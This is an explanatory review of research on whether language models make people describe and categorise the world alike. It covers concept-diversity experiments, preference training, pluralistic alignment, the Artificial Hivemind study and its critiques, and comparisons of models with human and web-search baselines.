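# Whether AI makes people describe the world alike, and whether preference data secures pluralism

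## What would it mean for AI to standardise how people represent the world?

Language models are AI systems trained to continue text. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and many writing assistants. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) point out in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that the same few models now produce text for hundreds of millions of people. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether this shared use makes people write more alike, and perhaps also represent the world more alike, meaning that they sort and describe things with more similar concepts, categories, associations and beliefs. Such a change is usually called homogenisation, which means a fall in the differences between people, or between the things they make, relative to what those differences would have been without AI.

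*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) lists some of the things a street can be to the people who use it: infrastructure, memory, risk, care, commerce, surveillance, refuge, exclusion, belonging. A traffic engineer and a woman who grew up on the street would start with different items. Suppose both ask a chatbot what makes a good street, and both get an answer about safety, accessibility, greenery and comfort. Nothing in that answer is wrong, but if enough people start from such answers, they may stop discussing the street as a place of memory, even though nobody has argued that they should.

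### Four levels at which people can become alike

Convergence is easiest to observe in wording, as when everyone describes a good street as "vibrant" and "walkable". People's ideas can also converge, so that every proposal has wider pavements and a row of trees, and so can their opinions, for instance on whether to let cars in. At a deeper level, people can come to share the categories in which they frame those opinions. Residents might all come to judge a street by its safety, accessibility and comfort, and disagree only about how well it does on each.

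Convergence in categories is hard to notice because people who share categories may still disagree. Two neighbours who disagree about whether a street is safe are both judging it by safety. Some researchers call a category scheme an ontology, a word Mushkani uses for an AI system's working commitments about what exists, what can be measured, how things relate and what counts as evidence. If a system rates a dangerous street as safe, better data can correct the error within its scheme, but more data of the same kind will not help a resident whose concern fits none of the scheme's categories.

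Evidence at one level does not settle what happens at another. Burtch (2026) shows this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* using computer code, where it is fairly easy to separate how a programmer writes something from what the programmer is trying to do. Burtch compared entries within the same contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. One measure counted short runs of symbols to capture surface form. The other used embeddings, lists of numbers that place pieces of code near each other when their purpose is similar. Entries had become more alike in surface form, but Burtch found no evidence of this in their approach. Contest code is a special case, since the organisers fix the goal and contestants gain by finding a method that others have missed. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude from surface form alone that the contestants now thought alike.

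A count of shared phrases can also miss similarity, because two people can express the same borrowed idea in their own words. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) sorts the common measures along these lines: word counts catch repetitive phrasing, language-inference models test how far the propositions or opinions in a set of texts vary, and embeddings serve as a proxy for meaning. It adds a measure of topics, which compares keywords from each answer instead of the full text. None of these measures detects a category scheme directly. The topic measure perhaps comes closest, because if "memory" never appeared as a keyword in a thousand answers about streets, we would at least have reason to suspect that the scheme leaves it out.

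### People differ in their concepts to begin with

AI can only homogenise how people represent the world if they represent it differently to begin with. People clearly differ in their political ideas, but it is less obvious that they differ in their concept of a finch. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of concept in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave half of them ten animals, including finch, penguin, salmon and whale, and the other half ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each participant was assigned one target, such as the finch. The nine other animals make 36 pairs, and for each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, the participant chose the animal more similar to a finch. Every pair came up twice, so the researchers could tell a settled view from a guess. People gave the same answer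 both times in 88% of cases.

Marti and colleagues then had to work out how many distinct concepts lay behind these strings of 36 choices. A single cluster for everybody would fit the answers badly, but fit alone could not settle the number, because one cluster per person would fit perfectly and explain nothing. To balance fit against simplicity, they used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, in which people join clusters the way arriving guests choose tables. When $n$ guests are already sitting, the next one joins a table of $m$ people with probability $m/(n+1)$ and opens a new table with probability $1/(n+1)$. Because guests are more likely to join larger tables, the model favours few clusters unless the answers support more.

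The model also allows for people answering the same question inconsistently. For each question, each cluster has its own probability of a given answer, which the model draws from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Two answers from the same cluster then agree with probability $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$. The researchers set $\alpha = 0.16$, which makes this 0.88, the rate at which people agreed with themselves. Differences no larger than one person's own inconsistency therefore don't lead the model to add a second cluster.

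With roughly 90 people per word, the model found between 5 and 13 concepts for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. An estimator that ecologists use to account for unobserved species put the number of concepts in the wider population as high as 50 for some words. These counts matter because no word had a single concept that nearly everyone shared. The chance that two random people shared a concept ranged from about 14% to 70% depending on the animal, and from 13% to 33% depending on the politician.

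Participants had little idea of this. On every trial they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them, and they guessed about two thirds across most of the range of actual agreement. Even those whose answer almost nobody shared mostly believed they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and again found 6 to 11 concepts per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than seals.

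The exact counts are uncertain. Participants saw each pair twice in one sitting, so they may have remembered their first answer. If they did, the model underestimated how much each person's judgements waver and counted too many clusters. But the questions were few and the participants fairly similar to one another, which would hide differences. The evidence that people vary looks much stronger than the estimate of how much. The similarity judgements date from August and September 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots played no part in the variation.

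Cultures can also differ in how they categorise things, and this difference need not show up in vocabulary or opinion. Sourati and colleagues cite research on children of the Menominee, a Native American people, who often group animals by ecological relations such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. Both groups of children know the same animals but differ on what makes two animals belong together.

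### How a language model comes by its answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began.

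Next, developers train the model further on example questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. Preference training follows, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through this and other training, completed the line about 2006 in two sentences, with Bush's name and his dates in office.

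Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. Preference training works on whole answers and teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. Lambert says its main effect is the warm, reliable style people now expect from chatbots, but rejects the view that training after pretraining changes only style. Developers also now use a growing share of their computing power after pretraining to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

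Human views therefore enter a chatbot in different ways. The people who wrote the pretraining text supplied theirs without being asked. People who compare answers take part deliberately, and they express their views by choosing among existing answers, usually written by a model.

### Diversity and pluralism

Diversity is measurable variation in a set of answers or a group of people. More of it is not always better. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics problem, where a good model returns the one correct answer rather than a range of incorrect ones. Pluralism is a condition in which several different views or values persist and are taken seriously.

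*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. In Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. In steerable pluralism, the model can faithfully answer from a requested perspective, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on passing cars. In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as people in some population would. If 30% of residents would ban cars from the street, about 30% of the model's answers would too.

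A chatbot's answers can be pluralistic without being diverse, and the reverse. If it gave everyone the same long answer, fairly laying out five views of a good street, there would be almost no diversity across answers, but it would still be pluralistic in the Overton sense. If it phrased one view in a thousand ways, a count of words would show plenty of diversity. This is a practical problem for researchers because answers tend to get longer after preference training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* therefore raises the possibility that some of the variety between answers moves into individual answers.

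All three forms of pluralism in the *Roadmap* concern a model's outputs. Mushkani goes beyond such outcome pluralism and asks for procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have authority over the categories and can have them revised.

### The homogenisation thesis

Sourati and colleagues make the strongest published case for concern in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that AI models reproduce the statistical regularities of their training text. Training favours frequent patterns that generalise easily and smooths over those of minorities, so different people who ask for help get similar answers. They add that these answers lean towards the norms and values of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated populations, because the training text does.

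The next link is from model to user. People often accept a suggestion that seems good enough instead of working out what they would say themselves, and the authors argue that they adopt its framing along with its phrasing. Because so many people use the same few models, these small changes all go in the same direction, and whole populations converge. Text written with AI then goes back into public discourse and into the training data for the next models, which learn from a narrower range of text.

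The effect may also reach people who never use a chatbot. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the authors' university, quotes Sourati on the pressure to adopt a way of speaking once everyone nearby uses it and it seems more credible. An earlier draft by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), under the same title, goes further, arguing that even small, closed groups develop variety out of their members' lives, but that a system shared by the whole world may prevent such variety from emerging.

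Sourati and colleagues respond to the objection that people have raised similar worries about every new medium since Plato feared that writing would weaken memory. They argue that schools, books and search engines supply knowledge or methods that people still have to absorb, and that people adapt these to what they already know. A language model can do the reasoning and phrasing for the user, in which case much of that adaptation never happens.

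They trace the effect in language, perspective and reasoning. Language corresponds roughly to wording, perspective to opinions, and reasoning to ideas and also, as the Menominee example suggests, categories. They see some benefits in standardisation, since too much diversity makes it harder to coordinate and communicate, and a standard language can shield speakers of nonstandard dialects from bias. They also say that nobody has yet followed people over the years to see how prolonged reliance on language models changes their reasoning, so this last step in the chain currently has the least direct evidence.

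### The hopeful reply

Sourati and colleagues list preference training as one cause of the narrowing, but other researchers see it as a possible remedy. They reason that people's choices between answers record how people differ. If developers collect such choices from enough people of enough kinds and preserve the differences in training, these researchers expect the models to offer many views, so that users have no single view to converge on.

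Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate this with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Preference data can in principle show who wants which, so a developer could build a model that serves both. Zhang and colleagues argue that every proposed way to build plural models requires first learning how people's preferences differ, whether the developer wants to personalise answers, combine preferences by a voting rule or match the spread of views in a population. For this purpose they have released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

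For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, partly about their values and issues that divide their communities, and to rate the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so later users of the data can see whose preference it was. Kirk and colleagues sought out differing perspectives expressly to avoid "value-monism and cultural homogenisation" in the opinions that models represent.

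The reply can hold even if preference training, as developers usually practise it, is not yet plural. Sorensen and colleagues, who want pluralistic models, complain that the usual methods fit the average preference and so treat variation between people as noise. On the hopeful view, better data and better ways of using them can correct this fault in the method.

AI companies have taken up part of the idea. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of questions on which reasonable people differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result. The rankings therefore shaped written rules rather than feeding directly into a reward model. The changes drew on preferences that the participants shared, and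 OpenAI left their disagreements, including those where no single default will satisfy everyone, to future research. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

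## How alike are the answers that AI systems give?

Chatbots can only lead people to describe a street alike if the chatbots themselves keep describing it in much the same way. Researchers have measured this repeatedly, and most find a lot of similarity. They disagree mainly about what baseline to compare it with. Any two answers to the same question will have something in common, whoever wrote them, so a similarity score means little without an estimate of how high it would have been anyway.

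### Turning sameness into a number

Most studies use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which Burtch compared pieces of code. One can picture the embedding of an answer as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where texts on related matters point in similar directions. For two answers with embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, the cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

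$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and is near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Some researchers report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

Cosine similarity takes little computation, even for millions of pairs, but it is only a rough guide to meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their judgements of shared meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.606. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Its two answers contained different definitions and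 differed in length and layout.

The alternative is to sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count treats an idea that turns up once in a thousand answers like one that turns up in half of them, so researchers often use the effective number of ideas. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that express idea $i$, the effective number is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The quantity in the brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about which idea the next answer will express. Suppose 80% of answers about a good street centre on safety, 10% on trade and 10% on memory. Safety contributes $0.8 \times 0.223 = 0.179$ and each of the others $0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.230$. The sum is 0.639, and $\exp(0.639)$ is about 1.9. Three ideas occur, but the answers are slightly less varied than if two ideas were equally common. Equal thirds would give exactly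 3. The calculation depends on a judgement about which answers express the same idea, and in large studies another language model usually makes that judgement.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Much of the recent argument concerns *Artificial Hivemind*, a study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor, which have many acceptable answers. They chose 100 of these and gave each one to 25 models, 50 times per model. The settings allowed a model's answers to vary by chance. At a temperature of 1.0, a model picks its next token according to the probabilities it has learnt, and a "top-p" of 0.9 excludes only the least likely tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the probability.

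Each model tended to give similar answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers each model gave to each request, and the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and a version of GPT-4o, from an American one, had an average similarity of 0.81. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

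The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If each model's answers had been distinct from the other models' answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the answers to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver", and wrote that the answers formed "just two primary clusters". For comparison, they reported that random pairs of answers from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

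### How similar are two different ideas?

The answers in those random pairs mostly respond to different requests, such as one about an invented religion and one about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two people answering the same request would give more similar answers than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore sought a harder comparison by asking how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

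Schaeffer and colleagues took the answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and sorted them by idea. They clustered the embeddings of the answers to 50 requests, and had a language model label the core idea of each answer to 15 requests. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by clustering and 0.70 by labelling, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The lowest similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported between models, 0.71, is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would typically score.

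Some of the sameness remains after this comparison. In the *Artificial Hivemind* data, same-request pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The remaining effect may be larger than this suggests, because the comparison answers also came from models, and a writing style common to all models would have raised the baseline too. Measuring by how much would require human answers.

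The evidence for two clusters was weaker. In a new set of answers from 15 more recent models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a two-dimensional plot retained only 25% to 41% of the variation. On the original answers, three clustering methods suggested about 4, 5 and 42 groups. The number of groups depended heavily on the method, but none of the methods found two.

They then used a language model, without embeddings, to identify what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original data, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues were wrong about the second cluster, weaving, but the first, rivers, was bigger than their description suggested. The effective number of images in the new answers was 6.2, largely because some models offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one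 metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, almost the same as in the example of the street.

Time was also a topic that favoured similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen eleven other topics in advance, including love, travel and the internet, and each model's answers about time were more alike than its answers about any of these. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. That is still few ideas for 750 answers, but the answers were far from all expressing the same one.

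The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, but this count has the same kind of problem. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25. Eight lies between the two extremes, and nobody knows what number 25 really different writers would produce.

Jiang and colleagues also did not ask any people for metaphors about time. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most still would. If so, the models would be reproducing a human habit rather than narrowing it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

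Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. In the October 2026 revision, they describe the plot in its caption as having "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", and they state that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline". They originally concluded that developers needed to solve the problem in training, because a sampling method meant to increase variety had not done so. They now call methods applied when a model answers "an important part of the solution", and present training as another part. The measurements have not changed, and one passage still refers to two primary visual clusters.

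### Models beside people

Wenger and Kenett had already compared models with people in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they write a chain of words, each the next to come to mind, and in the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Models from one company might resemble each other for uninteresting reasons, so the main comparison used seven models from seven developers.

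| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

A smaller cosine distance means more similar answers, so the models' answers were more alike than people's on every test. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. Wenger and Kenett also scored each respondent's originality separately, and models and people scored about the same, so a user who saw only one model's list of uses for a fork would have no reason to find it unoriginal.

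Models and people answered the same questions here, which removes the main weakness of the *Artificial Hivemind* comparison. The models' answers might still look alike because they share a writing style, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison with only single-word uses. The gap narrowed to 0.708 against 0.850, an effect size of 1.1, so style or length probably accounts for part of the original difference but not all of it.

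They also worried that some of their human participants might have used chatbots. Answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots spread were about as varied as those participants' answers, slightly more so on one test and less on the other two. Telling the models to be bold and promising $200 for the top score raised their average distance on the Alternative Uses Test to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for humans.

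Wenger and Kenett also used a longer list of objects to compare models from one company with models from different companies. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, and the seven unrelated models had an average of 0.445. Switching companies therefore added hardly more variety than switching models within one company. The comparison covered only a few models, all from 2024.

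Listing uses for a fork is also unlike what people normally ask of a chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared whole stories by ten models with stories that people had written for r/WritingPrompts, an online forum. Human raters found the models' plots more alike than the people's, and three automatic methods gave the same result. The most advanced models tended to write a generic story that resembled an individual human story well enough, but as a group they lacked the variety of human authors. These two studies concern invention, while Zhang and colleagues have compared 21 models with 15,000 people on values and preferences.

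### Chatbots beside web search

When a user asks a chatbot a factual question, the answer mostly replaces something they would otherwise have read, not something they would have imagined. One could compare a model's answers with its training data, and *Narrowing the Horizon* cites a definition of "generative monoculture" as output much narrower than that data. Outsiders rarely have the data, however, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used web search as the baseline instead.

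To count different claims about the world, the researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded requests per topic taken from a collection of templates. Each model answered once from memory and once with retrieval, in which a program finds relevant web passages and adds them to the request. A language model broke the resulting 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. Another program put two claims in the same class if each implied the other, and the researchers computed the effective number of classes for each topic.

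A fair comparison requires more than equal samples. A source with little to offer soon runs out of new claims, while a richer one keeps producing rare ones, so samples of equal size leave out more of the richer source. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated coverage, the chance that the next claim would belong to a class they had already seen. For a sample of $n$ claims in which $a$ classes appear once and $b$ appear twice, the estimate is

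$$V = 1 - \frac{a}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2b}{a(n-1)}}.$$

If 1,000 claims include 200 classes that appear once and 50 that appear twice, coverage is about 0.80. The researchers then discarded claims at random from the models with higher coverage until all had the same coverage.

Up to 40 pages from a Google search for just the topic name contained an average of 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was thus 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than search, but on these figures it was about 16% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, since the search results usually had lower coverage than the models.

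Few people would read 40 pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the comparison is about what a whole population might encounter, which is the right level for a question about homogenisation. Small models scored higher for variety than medium-sized ones, and large models scored lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so produce the same material. But the comparison counts false claims along with true ones, so some of the small models' extra variety could be mistakes.

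Retrieval made the answers considerably more varied, adding about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. It helped most where the search results were varied, as with topics about the United States. For eight other countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more for five of these countries, and the local-language pages significantly more for none. Some of this is to be expected because the requests were in English, but it means that an English-speaking user more often learns how English speakers describe another country's history than how its own people do.

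### Are models becoming more alike?

Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims had grown since late 2022 in three of their four model families, but not in Qwen. If that continued, it would ease the fear of "knowledge collapse", a long-run shrinking of the knowledge that people can reach. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found a less encouraging trend in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, which covered 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models from different companies released around the same time. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance between these models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

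Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model and request, but the trend ran in the same direction whichever models they picked to represent each company. They had no human participants, but they used the same embedding model as Wenger and Kenett, whose human participants averaged 0.738 on a version of the same test. If the two sets of figures are even roughly comparable, models' answers were already much more alike than people's in 2023 and have since become even more alike.

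Wright and colleagues counted the claims that a single model makes over many differently worded requests, while Patel and colleagues compared whole answers from different models. Qiu and colleagues help to show how much the choice of measure matters. They followed five families of freely downloadable models, with one release a year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between families fell by 10.0% when they compared embeddings of whole answers, much as Patel and colleagues would predict, but rose by 9.6% when they matched the same answers sentence by sentence. The families moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures of content and form that changed significantly.

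Each model nonetheless repeated itself more than its predecessor had, on 17 of 22 measures. Wright and colleagues instead report a growing variety of claims. These findings could both hold, because Qiu and colleagues gave a model the same request at least 30 times. A newer model may well vary its answers more across different questions while answering any one question more predictably. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

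Qiu and colleagues also found a way to judge the similarity between models without human answers. They took the distance between two answers from the same model as one end of a scale and the distance between random answers as the other:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

An $N$ of 1 means that answers from two models are as close as two answers from one model. For 18 current models, the average embedding distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model. This makes $N$ $0.719/0.794$, or about 0.91. Measured by overlap in exact phrasing, $N$ was only 0.34. The researchers' summary is that the models' answers are similar in content but different in wording. The random pairs inflate the embedding figure, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave, but the contrast between content and wording is hard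 to dismiss.

The claim that best holds up against a proper baseline is that different models answer the same creative request more alike than different people do. Chatbots also offer a narrower range of factual claims than a web search, though the difference is modest for the best model tested. A cosine similarity above 0.8 does not by itself show that two answers share an idea, and whether companies' models are converging depends on whether one compares whole answers or sentences. Researchers still lack a large set of human answers to the everyday requests that started the argument, demonstrably written without a chatbot.

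## Do AI systems sort the world into one set of categories?

Chatbots may describe a good street in similar ways because they sort streets by the same few concepts, or only because they have learnt the same phrases. Comparing their answers cannot show which explanation is right. Testing how a model relates one thing to another is more direct, and several researchers have borrowed tasks from psychology to do this.

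### Do simulated people have different concepts?

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a language model playing many different people would vary in its concepts as real people do.

People can give different answers even when they share the same vague association. Suppose 100 people choose a colour for "optimism" and divide among yellow, blue and pink. Each person may have a settled colour in mind, or they may all be picking more or less at random from the same three colours. Asking everyone twice, as Marti and colleagues did, helps to tell these cases apart.

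The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people matched 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", to one of 88 colours, twice for each word. The difference between two colours, written $\Delta E$, is their distance in a colour space designed to match human perception. A person's internal variation is the $\Delta E$ between their own two choices for a word. Population variation is the average $\Delta E$ between the choices of different people. With $N$ people, the score for a word $w$ is

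$$d_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert \Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}\rvert}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The score is 0 if people differ from themselves exactly as much as they differ from one another. If one person's two choices for "chalk" are 5 apart, and the choices of different people are 25 apart on average, that person contributes $20/\sqrt{2}$, or about 14. The human average across all words was 15.82.

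The other task was Marti and colleagues' similarity test on animals and politicians. Murthy and colleagues fitted the same kind of clustering model and scored each group by the probability that it held more than one concept of a word. People scored 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Read literally, 0.43 is hard to reconcile with the 5 to 13 concepts per animal that Marti and colleagues counted, so these scores are probably safer for comparing groups than for estimating how many concepts a group has.

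To simulate people, Murthy and colleagues gave a model a different persona each time, with a race, gender, home town, age and job. They created 150 simulated people for the colours and 1,800 for the similarity questions. For comparison, they tried opening the prompt with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, scrambling that sentence, and raising the temperature. They tested five pairs of models this way. In each pair, one model had gone through preference training and the other had gone through less or none.

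No model reached the human score on colours, and only a few, all without preference training, reached it on similarity. The preference-trained model in each pair usually scored about the same as its partner or lower, except in some settings for the pair based on Google's Gemma. On average across the models, preference training lowered the colour score by 0.495 and the similarity score by 0.079. If the colour figure is on the same scale as the human score of 15.82, preference training explains only a small part of the gap between models and people on that task.

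The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do on the similarity questions. But their disagreements rarely fell into clusters, as they would if some simulated people shared one concept of a finch and others shared another. The models also did not reproduce the greater variety in people's concepts of politicians. Irrelevant text increased the variety in the models' answers more than personas did, which suggests that much of the variety was noise. The word "skin" was one exception, because people mostly chose light tones and some of the models gave a wider range.

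These were small models from 2023 and early 2024, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Two of them gave so many unusable answers that the researchers dropped their results, which left three complete pairs for colours and four for similarity. One of the dropped models was paired with Llama-Chat, the only model in the study trained on human preferences. The others learnt from preferences that AI systems supplied. The results are therefore better evidence about AI-generated preference data than about human preference data.

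### The typical tree in newer models

Tests on newer models are simpler. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh 2026) gave 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to that request, whereas 31% of people in an American study had named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human figures. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. With one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2, compared with 8.9 for people. Parikh counted exact word matches, so the doubts about embeddings do not apply.

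The census measures which members of a category are typical, not where its boundaries lie, so a model that answers "oak" may still classify a palm as a tree. The narrowing is in the example given first. Oranges made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit but only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The human figures are also skewed, because they come from American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers. Parikh also tested three series of models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. These models moved most towards the common answers during training on example answers, before preference training began.

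Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 times for the first three words it associated with each of 25 sensitive concepts, such as gender and addiction. Durstewitz then compared the embeddings of these answers with those of answers people had given to the same task between 2011 and 2018. For 22 concepts, the model's associations were closer to an average person's than two people's were to each other. The distances between people's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's. By the reasoning of Murthy and colleagues, though, 20 answers from one model measure variation within a single respondent, which should be smaller than variation across a population. The result matters mainly because so many people put their questions to the same model. Neither Parikh nor Durstewitz repeated the two-part comparison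 on a current model.

### What default answers leave out

None of these tasks can reveal a category that the researcher did not think of. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to draw a tree, then told it that the user was from Iran, then made the request in Persian. The style changed, but the trees stayed much alike, each with a half-circle of symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk, no visible roots and nothing else living nearby. A botanist might instead have begun with the fungi that exchange nutrients with the roots. The researchers use a fourth request, which opened with the statement that everything in the world is connected, to illustrate how a different assumption about what a tree is can change what appears.

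They also put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard, once each. When asked what a human is, the chatbots might offer biological, philosophical and cultural definitions, but these all began from a separate individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after it was explicitly told to consider non-Western views. The chatbots tended to list Western traditions individually, such as rationalism or humanism, without calling them Western. They often put non-Western traditions into broad groups such as "Indigenous ontologies". There were exceptions, such as when Bard and GPT-4 mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan tradition in West Africa.

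A probe this small can show that a system's default answer sometimes omits a view the system can describe, but not how often this happens. With only one answer per question, a second try might have come out differently, and Haghighi and colleagues say they were not attempting a systematic audit. They also had no human comparison, and most people asked to draw a tree would quite possibly leave out the roots too.

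Chatbots asked about their own assumptions may also describe ones they don't use. When Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for its most general categories, in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, it gave categories from the philosophical literature that were not necessarily the ones it used. They therefore asked indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer. ChatGPT contrasted a living organism with an inanimate object, although the question mentioned neither category. From many such answers they assembled a fairly stable scheme that divides entities into concrete and abstract, concrete entities into objects and occurrences, and objects into natural and artificial.

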